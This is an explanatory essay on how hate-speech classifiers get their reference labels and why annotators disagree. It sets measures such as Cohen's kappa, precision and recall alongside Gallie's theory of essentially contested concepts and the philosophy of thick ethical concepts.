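# Hate speech and extremism as essentially contested concepts: what follows for classifiers

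## How a moderation classifier gets its labels

Content moderation means checking online posts against a platform's rules and removing or restricting those that break them. Large platforms carry more text than any staff could read. For example, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) collected 375 million public tweets from a single day in September 2022 for *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*. Platforms therefore use classifiers, programs that sort posts into categories such as "hate speech" or "extremism", usually by giving each post a score. Engineers train most classifiers on examples that people have labelled, test them on other labelled examples, and report how often the classifier's output matches the labels.

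Some categories are easy to label. Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, contrast labelling a photograph as a cat or a dog with labelling a post as toxic, where people's perceptions vary a good deal. Hate speech and extremism resemble toxicity in this respect. Calling a post hate speech both describes and condemns it, and competent speakers dispute when the term applies. The philosopher W. B. Gallie called evaluative concepts "essentially contested" when their users dispute their proper use endlessly but reasonably. Whether hate speech and extremism are such concepts matters to anyone who builds or relies on a classifier, because the classifier learns each category from the labels.

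### From policy to reference label

Take an invented comment on a social network: "Send them all back."

Labeling starts with the platform's written policy. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, defines hateful conduct as direct attacks on people on the basis of protected characteristics such as race, ethnicity and national origin. *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants* (2025), a ruling by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions on disputed posts, describes the rules as of April 2025. Meta then prohibited calls to exclude people of a particular national origin but not calls to exclude migrants, whom it protected only from the most severe attacks. So the comment may break the rule if "them" means Turks but comply if it means asylum seekers.

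This kind of policy leaves many cases open, and moderators work from more detailed guidelines, some of them unpublished. Under Meta's internal guidance, for instance, an allegation of serious crime broke the rule only if it covered more than half of a group, and reviewers were to leave the post up if this was unclear. Researchers who build classifiers write guidelines too. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann et al., 2026) studies comments under the TikTok videos of German political parties and breaks the label "anti-immigrant" into two yes-or-no questions. The first is whether the comment refers to immigrants, refugees, asylum seekers, foreigners or immigration policy. The second is whether it portrays these groups negatively, through hostility, stereotypes, deportation rhetoric or blame for social and economic problems. A comment gets the label only if both answers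 are yes. "Send them all back" would qualify if the annotator takes "them" to mean immigrants.

The same four words can therefore count as anti-immigrant under one set of guidelines and permissible under another, without anyone having made a mistake. The definition and its accompanying rulings and examples form the labelling standard, which people use to judge whether a label is right.

Human or model annotators then apply the standard. Hakimi and colleagues recruited eight German speakers through Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants, and kept six after a qualification round. One of the two they dropped had failed the attention checks, while the other had passed them but agreed with fellow annotators on the second question little more often than chance. That low agreement may well have been due to poor work, but a careful person with an unusual view of hostility could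 produce the same result, and the procedure provides no way to distinguish the two.

Several people label each test comment, and the most common way to combine their answers is a majority vote. One comment in the German study read, in translation, "the AfD is against criminal Ukrainians" (the AfD is a far-right party). All six annotators agreed it referred to immigrants. Four thought it portrayed them negatively and two did not, so the comment went into the test data as anti-immigrant, with a hard label that does not record the disagreement.

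Other teams handle disagreement between annotators differently. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two annotators labelled posts from the network Bluesky. In a random sample, they differed on 31 posts. They settled 21 by discussion, which also led them to refine the guidelines, and left 10 to a third annotator. In the two samples of moderated posts and posts close to them, they differed on 283 posts, and the third annotator decided all 283. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) checks an automatic scoring method against the majority of five annotators. It leaves out posts where the majority was "uncertain" or there was no unique majority, so its figure covers only posts on which the annotators could reach a verdict. In *Case as Judge* (2026), moderators accept a batch of labels once agreement exceeds 95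 per cent, and otherwise revise the labels and review them again.

Each of these procedures ends with one label per post, the reference label, which practitioners also call the gold label or the ground truth. The term "ground truth" overstates how reliable the label is. Hakimi and colleagues had an independent expert relabel 120 of their test comments without seeing the crowd's answers. The majority label was less dependable where the crowd had split. The expert matched it on 71.8 per cent of those comments, compared with 96.3 per cent of the comments where the crowd had been unanimous.

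### From trained model to action

Training adjusts a model until its outputs match the labels on a set of example posts as closely as possible. Hakimi and colleagues trained on 3,800 comments labelled by one annotator each and evaluated on another 1,200 with several labels each. They also had a large language model, GPT-5.2, answer the same two questions about roughly 25,000 comments. For three of the four base models they tried, classifiers trained on this larger machine-labelled set matched the reference labels from human votes better than classifiers trained on the human labels, at roughly a tenth of the cost. Meta says in its *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle* that its classifiers are also trained on thousands of human decisions, and that it updates the training data as its policies change.

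The trained classifier gives each new post a score. Suppose a platform automatically removes anything above 0.90 and sends anything between 0.60 and 0.90 to a human reviewer. A post saying "Send them all back" that scores 0.83 would go to the reviewer. If the upper threshold were 0.80, the platform would remove the post without a reviewer reading it. The operator chooses that threshold based on which kind of mistake seems worse.

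Evaluators count mistakes by comparing the classifier's decisions with the reference labels. A true positive (TP) is a post that the classifier flags and the reference label marks as hateful. A false positive (FP) is flagged but not marked as hateful, a false negative (FN) is marked as hateful but not flagged, and a true negative (TN) is neither flagged nor marked as hateful. Evaluators calculate the usual measures from these counts.

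- Accuracy is the share of all posts on which classifier and reference label match: (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN).
- Precision is the share of flagged posts that the reference label also marks as hateful: TP / (TP + FP).
- Recall is the share of posts marked as hateful that the classifier flags: TP / (TP + FN).

Accuracy on its own is misleading when the category is rare, as hate speech is. Tonneau and colleagues had three native speakers label each of 540,000 tweets under Twitter's own policy, and estimated that 0.29 per cent of tweets were hateful, on average across eight languages. At that rate, about 290 in 100,000 tweets would be hateful, and a program that flagged nothing would be 99.71 per cent accurate. A program that flagged 400 of those 100,000 tweets, 145 of them correctly, would have a recall of 50 per cent and a precision of about 36 per cent. Its accuracy would be 99.60 per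 cent, slightly lower than that of the program that flagged nothing.

Precision and recall also trade off, because a lower threshold flags more hateful posts but also more harmless ones. Tonneau and colleagues found no threshold at which any classifier they tested did well on both. Much of the difficulty came from tweets that were profane or aggressive but attacked no protected group. The scores were still good for ranking, since about half of all hateful tweets were in the top 3.2 per cent. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using classifiers to decide what human reviewers look at first.

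All of these measures treat the reference label as correct. Their value is harder to judge when people dispute the label, and it depends partly on how much annotators disagree and why.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of posts to which two annotators give the same label. This overstates their agreement, because two people who clear most posts will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two annotators, A and B, label 100 posts.

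| | B flags | B clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| A clears | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 80 posts, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each flags 30 per cent of the posts and clears 70 per cent. If they did so independently of each other, both would flag a given post with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and both would clear it with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which makes a chance agreement of 0.58. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, as a fraction of the most that was possible beyond chance:

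κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and a kappa of 0 means no more than chance.

A score of 0.52 is ordinary for the field, even a little high. Pairs of annotators in the German study averaged 0.47. For *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), three annotators per language judged whether Reddit comments might be toxic. Their agreement ranged from 0.32 for German and Dutch to 0.60 for Turkish on Fleiss's kappa, a version for more than two annotators. The paper cites a common convention that treats 0.2 to 0.6 as fair to moderate. Inexperience doesn't fully explain such scores, since Sang and Stanton cite an earlier study in which two expert moderators reached only 0.46.

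Kappa measures reliability, the degree to which different annotators give the same label, not whether the labels are right. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, point out that annotators can agree because they share a misreading of the concept or a flawed assumption. Kappa also does not identify why annotators disagree. A kappa of 0.52 could come from two tired annotators or from two attentive ones who differ on principle.

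### Four reasons to differ

Suppose annotator A flags "Send them all back" and annotator B clears it. Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers with annotation experience. They distinguish several sources of problems with labels, four of which could explain this disagreement.

B's label may be a slip, caused by tiredness or a wrong click, that B would correct on seeing it again. Researchers can test for this by giving the same annotator the same post some weeks later. A slip should disappear the second time, unlike a settled opinion. Researchers rarely run this test. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 56 papers that report it, out of more than 80,000 in the main archive of computational linguistics.

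A and B may disagree because they lack context. The comment doesn't say who or what "them" refers to, and it could sit under a video about refugees or one about a shipment of faulty phones. Hakimi's annotators saw comments without the videos, and the expert who checked their work noted that the text alone could not establish a link to immigrants in some terse comments. The identity of the speaker can matter as much. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026), a paper on how language technology should handle differing judgements, gives the example of a reclaimed slur, which may or may not be hate speech depending on who wrote it. In these cases, seeing the video or the author's profile would settle the disagreement between A and B.

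The annotators may also disagree because the boundary is vague. Suppose both know that "them" refers to people whose asylum claims have failed, and the guidelines require annotators to flag hostility. They agree that contempt and sweeping language count towards hostility and that a reference to legal procedure counts against it. But the guidelines don't specify where hostility begins, so the two annotators draw the line in different places. A ruling can set the line, as Meta's more-than-half rule does for allegations of crime. Either annotator could adopt such a ruling without changing their mind about what hate speech is.

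Finally, A and B may disagree about what makes speech hateful. A thinks a demand to expel a whole group is hateful, however polite, because it denies the group's members equal standing. B thinks speech is hateful only if it expresses contempt or calls for violence, and that expulsion is a policy any citizen may advocate. Both have read the comment carefully, know the context, and would give the same answers next month.

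Oversight Board members split over a post saying that Germany needed no more "gang rape specialists", although they had the post, the policy and Meta's explanation in front of them. They disagreed partly about whether the phrase covered most immigrants. They also disagreed about when removal is justified, which more care or background would not have settled. The majority thought it proper to consider the cumulative effects of such posts, while a minority would have accepted removal only for incitement to likely and imminent violence or discrimination.

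The frequency of each cause of disagreement is hard to establish. Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, sorted 2,574 tweets on which five crowdworkers had disagreed about offensiveness. The main reason was the annotators' own beliefs or sensitivities for 1,699 tweets, ambiguous language such as sarcasm or metaphor for 503, missing information for 360, and carelessness for only 12. The ranking is plausible, but the proportions are uncertain. The tweets came from a dataset with strict quality control, which would have reduced careless errors, and about 40 per cent of them fitted more than one category. The scheme has no category for vague guidelines, so some disagreements they caused were probably attributed to annotators' beliefs or sensitivities. The linguist who sorted the tweets also had to infer personal bias from how divisive a tweet's topic was,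 which the survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) identifies as a weakness.

Schouten and colleagues instead asked annotators to explain their own disagreements on 47 English comments. Looking back, the annotators found annotation errors in 2 to 21 per cent of comments, depending on the question, far more than an outside reader had found in the tweets. They set aside answers that were compatible with one another and attributed most of the remaining disagreements to differences of perspective. However, the annotators had already agreed on whether each comment was toxic, so the exercise could not examine disputes over that first judgement.

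### The question that remains

Closer supervision reduces slips, showing more of the conversation supplies context, and a ruling clarifies a vague boundary. The remedy for differences of view is less obvious. Harvey and colleagues recommend treating them like unclear instructions, by improving the instructions or refining the categories. But a definition precise enough to settle the case of A and B has to match one of their views, and the person who holds the other view can follow the definition and still think it wrong.

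The first part of the question is whether better definitions can resolve a disagreement of this kind, or only get people who still disagree to apply the same labels. The second is what a claim of accuracy means if definitions cannot resolve the disagreement. Companies routinely make such claims. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), for example, describes testing more advanced AI systems "to deliver more accurate content enforcement". A classifier that clears "Send them all back" has made an error if A wrote the labelling standard, but is correct if B wrote it.

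## Essentially contested concepts

Two annotators can read the same comment with equal care and still disagree about what makes speech hateful. Gallie (1956) argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* that some disputes of this sort don't arise because one side is confused or because the two sides are using the word to promote different policies. His examples were "art", "democracy", "social justice" and "a Christian life". He thought that no argument ends the disputes over these terms, even though each side has "perfectly respectable" arguments and evidence.

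Gallie began with two kinds of disagreement about a picture. People who disagree about whether the artist used oils or tempera normally mean the same thing by "oils", but people who disagree about whether the picture is a work of art may well have different ideas of how to use "work of art". Gallie tried to explain why the second kind of dispute continues for some concepts, rather than to end it by discovering a meaning everyone can accept or proposing one for everyone to adopt.

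### The champions

His model is an imaginary sport, similar to skittles, in which teams bowl at objects. The team that plays best is called "the champions", but there is no score, season or judge. Each team has its own style, emphasising speed, direction, swerve or spin, although every bowler needs some of each.

Each team has loyal supporters who try to win over the undecided. At any moment one team has the largest and loudest following, and everybody may admit that it is the "effective" champion. The other supporters still call their own side the champions, or the true champions, because they believe it plays best. They disagree about which team deserves the title and about what should earn it. A supporter of the fast team can admit that a rival bowled straighter but deny that straightness matters so much. An umpire could settle this only by adopting somebody's view of good bowling.

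### Seven conditions

Gallie drew seven conditions from this model and tested them on democracy, meaning the popular ideal behind many revolts, constitutions and party programmes rather than the institutions of any one country.

The concept must be appraisive, meaning that applying it credits something with value. People usually call a decision democratic to approve of it. Gallie wrote only of valued achievements, but the condition extends naturally to terms of condemnation. Van der Burg (2016), in *Law as a Second-Order Essentially Contested Concept*, notes that other scholars have counted "injustice" and "terrorism" as contestable in this way.

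The valued thing must also be internally complex, with several parts, even though people value it as a whole. Democracy, for example, includes the power of a majority to choose and remove governments, the equal right of all citizens to reach political office, and their continuing participation in political life at every level.

Diverse describability means that people can rank these parts in different orders, none of them absurd at the outset. One democrat puts elections first and another puts participation first. Gallie considered the objection that the power to remove a government is a requirement of democracy, not one feature among several. He replied that a society with much equality and participation might respond well to public opinion without competitive elections. Many democrats would reject that reply, but they would then be ranking elections above the other features, as his account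 predicts. His list of features is too tidy, though, because people also interpret the same criterion differently and add or drop criteria, as the political theorist William Connolly observed (cited by Van der Burg).

A further condition is openness, meaning that the achievement must be able to change with circumstances in ways nobody can prescribe beforehand. Art is the clearest example, because no one can say which new forms people will later value as art.

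Gallie argued that all four of these features are necessary. If something is merely complex, people can classify it in several ways, and insisting on one would be absurd without some special reason. If it is also valued, people have such a reason, because one ranking may serve moral or artistic persuasion better than another. Experience might still show that a single ranking persuades nearly everyone. Openness makes this unlikely, because future circumstances may reveal merits in a rival that nobody had noticed.

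The condition of mutual recognition requires each party to know that others contest its use of the concept and to have some appreciation of their criteria. A critic who values paintings for what they express, for example, knows that other critics look first at the arrangement of colour. In *Is the Rule of Law an Essentially Contested Concept (in Florida)?* (2002), a study of the disputed American presidential election of 2000, Waldron doubted that ordinary partisans have this awareness. Many of them think their own account of democracy is the only valid one. Van der Burg therefore requires only that people actually appeal to the concept in debate, and he uses this weaker condition to separate contested concepts from contestable ones. If a community agrees about democracy for a generation, its concept of democracy is contestable but not contested during that time.

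All the parties must also acknowledge an exemplar, an original model from which they derive their own use of the concept. In the imaginary sport, the exemplar is an earlier team, or a line of teams, whose play everyone regards as the way to play. For democracy, Gallie pointed to a long tradition of demands, revolts and reforms against inequality, and noted that many movements claim inspiration from the French Revolution. He admitted that art fits less well, because it has several independent traditions.

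Finally, it must be plausible that competition improves what the parties are competing over. The fast team might never have become so good without trying to win supporters from the accurate one. Gallie thought rival views of art had probably stimulated art in this way. He was less sure about democracy, where the rivalry might only inflame conflicts between nations. He also accepted that competition could sometimes ruin the activity or do too much harm.

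For Gallie, the conditions up to mutual recognition define an essentially contested concept, while the exemplar and the improvement through competition justify continuing to use it. He also conceded that none of his real examples fits all seven conditions precisely, so they work better as a model for comparison than as a checklist.

### Vague, ambiguous or merely undecided

Many stubborn disputes over a word have simpler causes. One is vagueness, where only the boundary of the concept is unclear. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard example, a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers a lorry, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles and roller skates. As van der Burg explains, an authority can settle this by stipulating a definition. If skateboards later raise the same question, another ruling will settle it. A cyclist may think the ban is unfair,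 but can't reasonably object that it misrepresents what a vehicle is.

If a government declared that "democracy" means competitive elections, people who put participation first would say the government had got democracy wrong, even if they obeyed the ruling. Waldron pointed out that people also disagree about central cases. Some people consider the United States a leading example of democracy, while others think it lacks important features of social democracy.

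Gallie called contested concepts "persistently vague", by which he meant that one proper use of such a concept gives no sure guide to the next. This openness differs from having unclear boundaries, but a concept can have both. A ruling may then settle the marginal cases without resolving the dispute about what matters most.

Ambiguity is easier to recognise than essential contestedness. An English visitor says that footballers may not handle the ball, and her American host says that they do it all the time. Once they give the two games different names, they have nothing left to argue about. *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism* (Evnine, 2014) offers a harder case. One speaker says that conservatism is really about not rushing into social change, and another says that it is about protecting individuals from government. A philosopher could call the first view "conservatism*"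 and the second "conservatism+", but the new names will satisfy neither speaker if each claims to represent what conservatism truly is.

One way to test whether people are arguing about the same thing is to replace the disputed word with two new ones, one for each meaning, and see whether they still disagree. The test is imperfect, because people who mean different things may still refuse the new words out of stubbornness or because the old one is popular.

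Other disputes are simply undecided. Scientists may argue over rival hypotheses for decades, but Gallie observed that they share general methods for choosing between them, and that most theories are eventually refuted decisively. Analysing the paint would settle the question about oils and tempera.

Asking other people can settle a dispute about the use of a word. Van der Burg imagines two people who disagree about whether a flower is orange or yellow and agree to consult five others. If all five give the same answer, the person they contradict has good reason to revise his idea of the colour. Someone who thinks participation matters most to democracy has no comparable reason to change his mind because five neighbours think elections matter most. Most reference labels are settled by majority vote, which is good evidence about a category only if, as with "orange", other people's answers give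 a dissenter good reason to revise his view.

The word "essentially" overstates the evidence that these disputes are endless. The length of a dispute proves little, because one that has lasted a century may end next year, and the seven conditions give only limited support to the prediction that it will never end. Pennanen (2021), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, a critical history that shares Gallie's title, concludes that no single condition or clear combination of conditions guarantees an endless dispute. Evnine prefers to call such contests "endemic". Any rich tradition contains elements that conflict with one another, so rival groups are very likely, though not certain, to form around them.

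### What the rivals share

Philosophers often describe these disputes using the distinction between a concept and a conception, which John Rawls introduced and Ronald Dworkin made popular. The concept is what the parties share, and a conception is one party's worked-out account of it. For example, the British and German parliamentary systems differ in many ways, but van der Burg treats both as embodying defensible conceptions of democracy. In the imaginary sport, the supporters share the concept of playing the game best but have rival conceptions of good bowling.

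This vocabulary is useful, but it does not explain what the parties have in common. Evnine describes a dilemma. If the parties agree on a definition, they are disputing only the details, not the concept itself. If they share no definition, they may be talking past each other like the two football fans.

Gallie relied on the exemplar to escape this problem, arguing that people who dispute a concept don't need a common definition because they have a common model to follow. The philosopher Ernest Gellner objected that this contradicts the idea of an essentially contested concept. As Evnine reports, he accused Gallie of writing as though an uncontested version of each concept lay "hidden away in some Platonic heaven". On that view, the dispute has a right answer, and whoever comes closest to the exemplar has found it.

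The reply is that an exemplar is a piece of history, and accepting its authority does not settle how to rank its features. Evnine gives a deliberately simplified example from the United States. The Christian Right and the Christian Left both look to the Bible and the life of Jesus, and may even agree on which books the Bible contains, but the Right emphasises the laws of Leviticus and the Left emphasises the Sermon on the Mount.

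Evnine develops the exemplar into a theory of how such words get their meaning. He starts from the philosophers Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke's account of words like "water". On their account, people first attached the word to samples of a liquid, and it now applies to whatever is of the same kind as those samples, even if speakers can't describe that kind correctly. Evnine argues that "Christianity" is similarly attached to an early stage of a tradition and applies today to that stage's rightful heir.

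The dispute is then about inheritance. Evnine compares it to two children claiming their parents' cow, one because the parents loved her best and the other because he is the eldest. Giving the cow a second name would not settle their dispute. A court could, but religious, political and artistic traditions have no court with accepted authority to choose their heirs. Rival groups still argue about definitions because a favorable definition helps their claim. If Christianity is defined by love, for example, a group that bases its claim on love can present itself as the heir by definition.

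Gellner also objected that the way a concept works today does not depend on its history. He asked whether relations between the churches would have been different if historians had disproved the existence of Christ. Evnine answers that the exemplar includes stories, institutions and a tradition's own understanding of its past, so such a discovery need not matter. But he accepts that a term's status as essentially contested does depend on a real history.

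This reading avoids the dilemma but excludes most of the usual examples. Evnine doubts that social justice, freedom or power count as essentially contested concepts. Democracy qualifies as the name of a historical movement but not of a political idea. He thinks arguments over whether Buddhism or Marxism is a religion are closer to the kind that a stipulated definition can settle.

Others have looked for something looser than an exemplar. Waldron suggested that the parties may be offering different answers to a common problem. Van der Burg drops the exemplar and proposes that contestable concepts refer, directly or indirectly, to ideals, by which he means complex values that nobody can formulate exactly and that people can rarely realise in full. Privacy is an ideal in this sense, whereas winning an Olympic gold medal is only a goal, because anyone can say what it takes. An 1890 article described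 privacy as the right to be left alone, and the understanding of it has since changed drastically, partly in response to technology. Every formulation of an ideal leaves something out, so there are always grounds for proposing another. The proposal explains a good deal, but if nobody can formulate an ideal exactly, it is hard to show that two people have the same one in mind.

Pennanen reviews these and other attempts to find the source of the dispute in the structure of the concept, and thinks they all fail. If there is a common core that nobody disputes, the parties disagree only about the edges of the concept. Explaining the dispute as different rankings of an agreed list of features leaves out disputes about what belongs on the list. He looks instead at what people do with concepts. People who share a human problem try to persuade one another how to form a concept that is still unfinished.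 They decide to treat each other's uses as relevant to the same question, although strictly speaking they may be using different concepts. An "essentially contested concept" is then a way of grouping these conflicting uses together, which an observer or the parties themselves can adopt.

This seems the most promising answer to the dilemma, because people can disagree about which concept to adopt without already sharing a definition. It also means that identifying an essentially contested concept requires looking, case by case, at the arguments people actually have, and not just at the concept's meaning.

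### Relativism and the best interpretation

Gallie argues that people can have a reason to change which use of a concept they favour, even if no argument can settle which use is best. He expected critics to call his paper a "disguised betrayal of reason", since every use may then seem as good as any other. In his example, a spectator supports one team but also sees the appeal of another. When the other team's fast bowlers play brilliantly, he appreciates more fully something he already valued in the exemplar, and he changes sides. Their performance gives the other spectators a reason to switch too, but not a decisive one. It unsettles some of his fellow supporters without converting them, and fans of more distant teams take notice.

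The same can happen in politics. Someone who puts elections first but also values participation might visit a city where elections are fair but residents have no other influence on decisions. The visit could lead her to change her ranking. An opponent could admit that the city is a troubling case without changing his. Her change of mind would be reasonable in a way that one caused by threats or flattery would not be.

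This answer shows only that a change of sides can be rational given where a person starts, and Gallie conceded that some differences in starting point have no logical justification. He left the question of why different aspects of democracy appeal to different groups to psychology and history. Pennanen adds that a rational change of sides does not prove that the two sides were disputing the same concept.

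Still, the charge of relativism goes too far. Van der Burg describes Gallie's position as pluralism, the view that several conceptions, but not necessarily all, have good arguments behind them. For example, a person who called hereditary absolute rule democratic would find little support in a tradition of revolts against inequality.

Dworkin defended a stronger view, often called realism. He argued that people engaged in legal practice assume that one conception is better than its rivals, and that it may give the right answer to a legal question. This is compatible with much of what Gallie said. Gallie denied that there is a general principle for deciding which use is best, but a question can have an answer even if there is no method for finding it. For example, there was some number of birds in the air over London at noon yesterday, though nobody can now establish what it was.

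The comparison may make realism look more plausible than it is, because everyone agrees on what counting birds involves. A realist about democracy has to say what makes one conception the best, and any explanation is likely to rely on a ranking of values that opponents reject. Evnine thinks that without something like a legal system, there is no determinate fact about which party is the rightful heir. Van der Burg holds that no conception of democracy is best in the abstract, though one may suit a particular setting. One person, one vote may be the most important principle in a state, while accountability and participation may matter more in a workplace. He prefers to read Dworkin as describing what the parties to a legal dispute sincerely believe.

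If realism is correct, either A or B may be mistaken about hateful speech, but realism does not give them a way to end their dispute. A third annotator who votes with A adds to the count but does not show that A has the better view.

### Disputes about the label

In April 2016 van der Burg found 5,760 results on Google Scholar for Gallie's phrase "essentially contested concept". Many writers, especially in law, use it more loosely than Gallie did, for any concept that people dispute fiercely with no resolution in sight. Waldron had already criticised this habit. In *The Rule of Law as an Essentially Contested Concept* (2021), he warns against reading "essentially contested" as "very, very contested", because the label then becomes a reason to avoid the concept.

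Waldron defends the narrower idea. Almost all the participants in the Florida recount of 2000 appealed to the rule of law, and he argues that the long dispute over that ideal enriches the purposes for which people invoke it. Gallie had similarly hoped that people who recognised a concept as essentially contested would see their rivals as a permanent source of useful criticism and argue better as a result.

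He also saw a danger that people who gave up hope of converting their opponents might decide to silence them. He replied that those who reason only while they expect to win were never very reasonable, and that this danger has no logical bearing on his analysis. That may be true, but it does not answer the practical worry. Evnine is more sceptical about the benefits. Rival Christians have burnt and tortured one another, and people who regarded their quarrel as good for the tradition would be only half serious about it.

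A strict test would help prevent careless use of the label, but people may also dispute whether a concept passes. Van der Burg calls a concept second-order essentially contested when people continue to dispute whether it is essentially contested at all. His main example is law. Legal positivists generally hold that law can be defined by descriptive features, such as the sources of its rules. Many of their opponents reply that such a definition misses the value of legality, an ideal they think law is directed towards. If the positivists are right, law is not an appraisive concept and fails the most basic of Gallie's conditions.

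The legal philosopher Kenneth Ehrenberg has suggested dividing such concepts into descriptive and evaluative parts. In law, the descriptive part would be a system of rules and the evaluative part would be the ideal of legality, and only the ideal would be essentially contested. Van der Burg accepts the logic but points out that the two schools disagree about this separation itself, so there may be no neutral way to make it.

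Democracy can raise the same problem. A political scientist may define it by a list of minimum conditions, regard the list as a neutral tool, and expect disagreement to stop once colleagues adopt it. A critic who thinks democracy aims at equality will object that the list omits the point of the concept, and will see the list as one more conception of democracy, as open to challenge as the rest.

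## Thick concepts and whether description can be separated from evaluation

Ehrenberg's proposal to divide law into a descriptive part and an evaluative part works only if the two can be separated. If hate speech can be divided in the same way, engineers could train a classifier to detect the descriptive part and leave the condemnation to people. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether words like "rude", "cruel" and "courageous" can be divided this way.

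### Cruel, wrong and red

Someone who calls a jacket red describes it without praising or criticising it. Someone who calls an act wrong condemns it but says little about what happened, since lying, theft and assault may all be wrong. Someone who calls an act cruel condemns it and also says that it involved suffering. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams called concepts like cruelty "thick". Philosophers call general evaluative concepts like wrong and good "thin".

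Williams's thick concepts are both "action-guiding" and "guided by the world", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* explains. Learning that a plan is cruel usually gives people a reason to drop it, and whether it is cruel depends on the facts of the plan. Williams thought that thin concepts, such as "wrong", guide action but are not guided by the world. Moral realists would disagree, since they think the world also determines which acts are wrong. Samuel Scheffler objected that "just", "fair" and "consent" describe more than "good" does but less than "cruel", so thickness may be a matter of degree.

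R. M. Hare, who drew a similar distinction in 1952, suggested asking which part of a word's meaning could change more easily, the description or the evaluation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains, if free-market enthusiasts began using "selfish" as praise, other people would still understand them, but if they began using it for generous acts, people would think they had the wrong word. With "good", the evaluation is harder to change. We would be appalled by a man who called torture good, but we would understand him, whereas a man who used "good" to criticise kindness would seem not to know the word. "Hate speech" is like "selfish" on this test, because a person who said he enjoyed hate speech would shock his listeners without confusing them.

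### Thick but not contested

A thick concept need not be essentially contested. Williams imagined a "hypertraditional" society, as uniform and unreflective as possible, whose members used only thick concepts in their ethical thinking. Their concept of cowardice would combine description and evaluation, yet they might never disagree about who was a coward.

Concepts can also invite endless dispute without being evaluative. Pekka Väyrynen uses the example of pain. One day brings hours of mild pain, and another a few short bursts of severe pain. Which day was more painful depends on how a person weighs intensity against duration. A full record of both days would not settle the question, and new circumstances could give people reasons to change the weights. "Painful" therefore has the complexity and openness that Gallie required. Yet in *Essential Contestability and Evaluation*, Väyrynen argues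 that the word is not evaluative in meaning, because someone who denied that pain was bad might be badly mistaken but would not have misunderstood the word. He makes similar arguments about "species" and "money".

On his account, these disputes arise because a concept has several dimensions that people can weigh differently. Many evaluative concepts have several dimensions, which would explain why people contest them so often. So whether hate speech is essentially contested depends on whether it has several dimensions and whether people have good reasons to weigh them differently. Showing that it is a thick concept does not establish this.

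### A description plus an attitude

Thick terms somehow "hold together" evaluation and description, in the words of Väyrynen (2011), in *Thick Concepts and Variability*. Philosophers disagree about how.

On the simplest view, a thick word expresses a description plus an attitude. Hare and Simon Blackburn defended versions of this view. Hare's model was the ethnic slur. "Kraut" picks out Germans and adds contempt, so a speaker who doesn't share the contempt can say "German" without leaving out any facts. Hare admitted that English rarely has a neutral equivalent for a word like "rude", but he thought one was possible. People can already use scare quotes or a certain tone to show that they mean "rude" only as a description.

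Blackburn argued that people need to separate description from evaluation in order to criticise a thick concept. His example was men who call adult women cute. In his view they are admiring an infantile, unthreatening appearance, and a critic has to be able to identify that appearance before objecting to the admiration. But a rough description is enough for that, even if it doesn't fit all and only the women these men would call cute.

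It is hard to define cruelty exactly in purely descriptive terms. "An act that causes suffering" covers dentistry as well as cruelty. "An act that causes suffering for pleasure" leaves out the cruelty of an official who evicts a sick family because he can't be bothered to read their file. "An act that causes unjustified suffering" is more accurate, but only because "unjustified" is itself evaluative.

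Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka (2009) kept the descriptive and evaluative parts but gave evaluation a larger role. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they analysed "distributively just" to mean roughly that a distribution is good and that certain features it has as a distribution make it good. The phrase's meaning does not specify those features, so two people can mean the same thing by "just" even if one thinks equality makes a distribution good and the other thinks rewarding effort does. Their analysis of "courageous" contains a second evaluation. A courageous act is good because the person accepts harm, or the risk of it, for the sake of goods that outweigh the harm. Applying this analysis requires a view about which goals are worth the risk.

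One could analyse hate speech in the same way, as speech that is bad because of some feature of how it treats people as members of a group. Annotators A and B, who disagreed about "Send them all back", could then mean the same thing by "hate speech" and still disagree about which feature makes it bad. A would say the feature is the denial of equal standing, and B would say it is contempt or a call for violence.

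John McDowell and Williams held that cruelty is a single concept, which nobody can split into a neutral description and a judgement that cruelty is bad. This view fits the failure to find an exact description, but its defenders have to explain how one undivided meaning can be both descriptive and evaluative. Jonathan Dancy suggested that a person understands "water" if they can tell what is water, but understands "courage" only if they also know why courage matters in practice. Critics reply that courage, like water, may matter to people only because of what they happen to want.

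Engineers do not need philosophers to settle this dispute, because Elstein and Hurka agree with McDowell that knowing the descriptive part of a thick concept is not enough to apply it. A classifier would have a purely descriptive target only on the simplest account, in which the description alone determines what the word covers.

### People who reject a word's evaluation

Väyrynen doubts that the evaluation belongs to the meaning of a thick word. He argues that when someone calls a show lewd, their main point is that it was sexually explicit in a certain way. The speaker takes for granted that such displays are bad, and listeners pick up the disapproval because they know that most people who use the word disapprove.

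His evidence comes from people who find a thick word objectionable because they reject the values that go with it. Some people see nothing especially good about sexual restraint, for example, and avoid calling anyone chaste. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they are also reluctant to say "Isolde isn't chaste" or to ask "Is Isolde chaste?" Neither sentence implies that she is chaste. If "chaste" simply asserted something good about a person, the denial and the question should be harmless. The reluctance makes more sense if the approval is a background assumption that comes with using the word at all.

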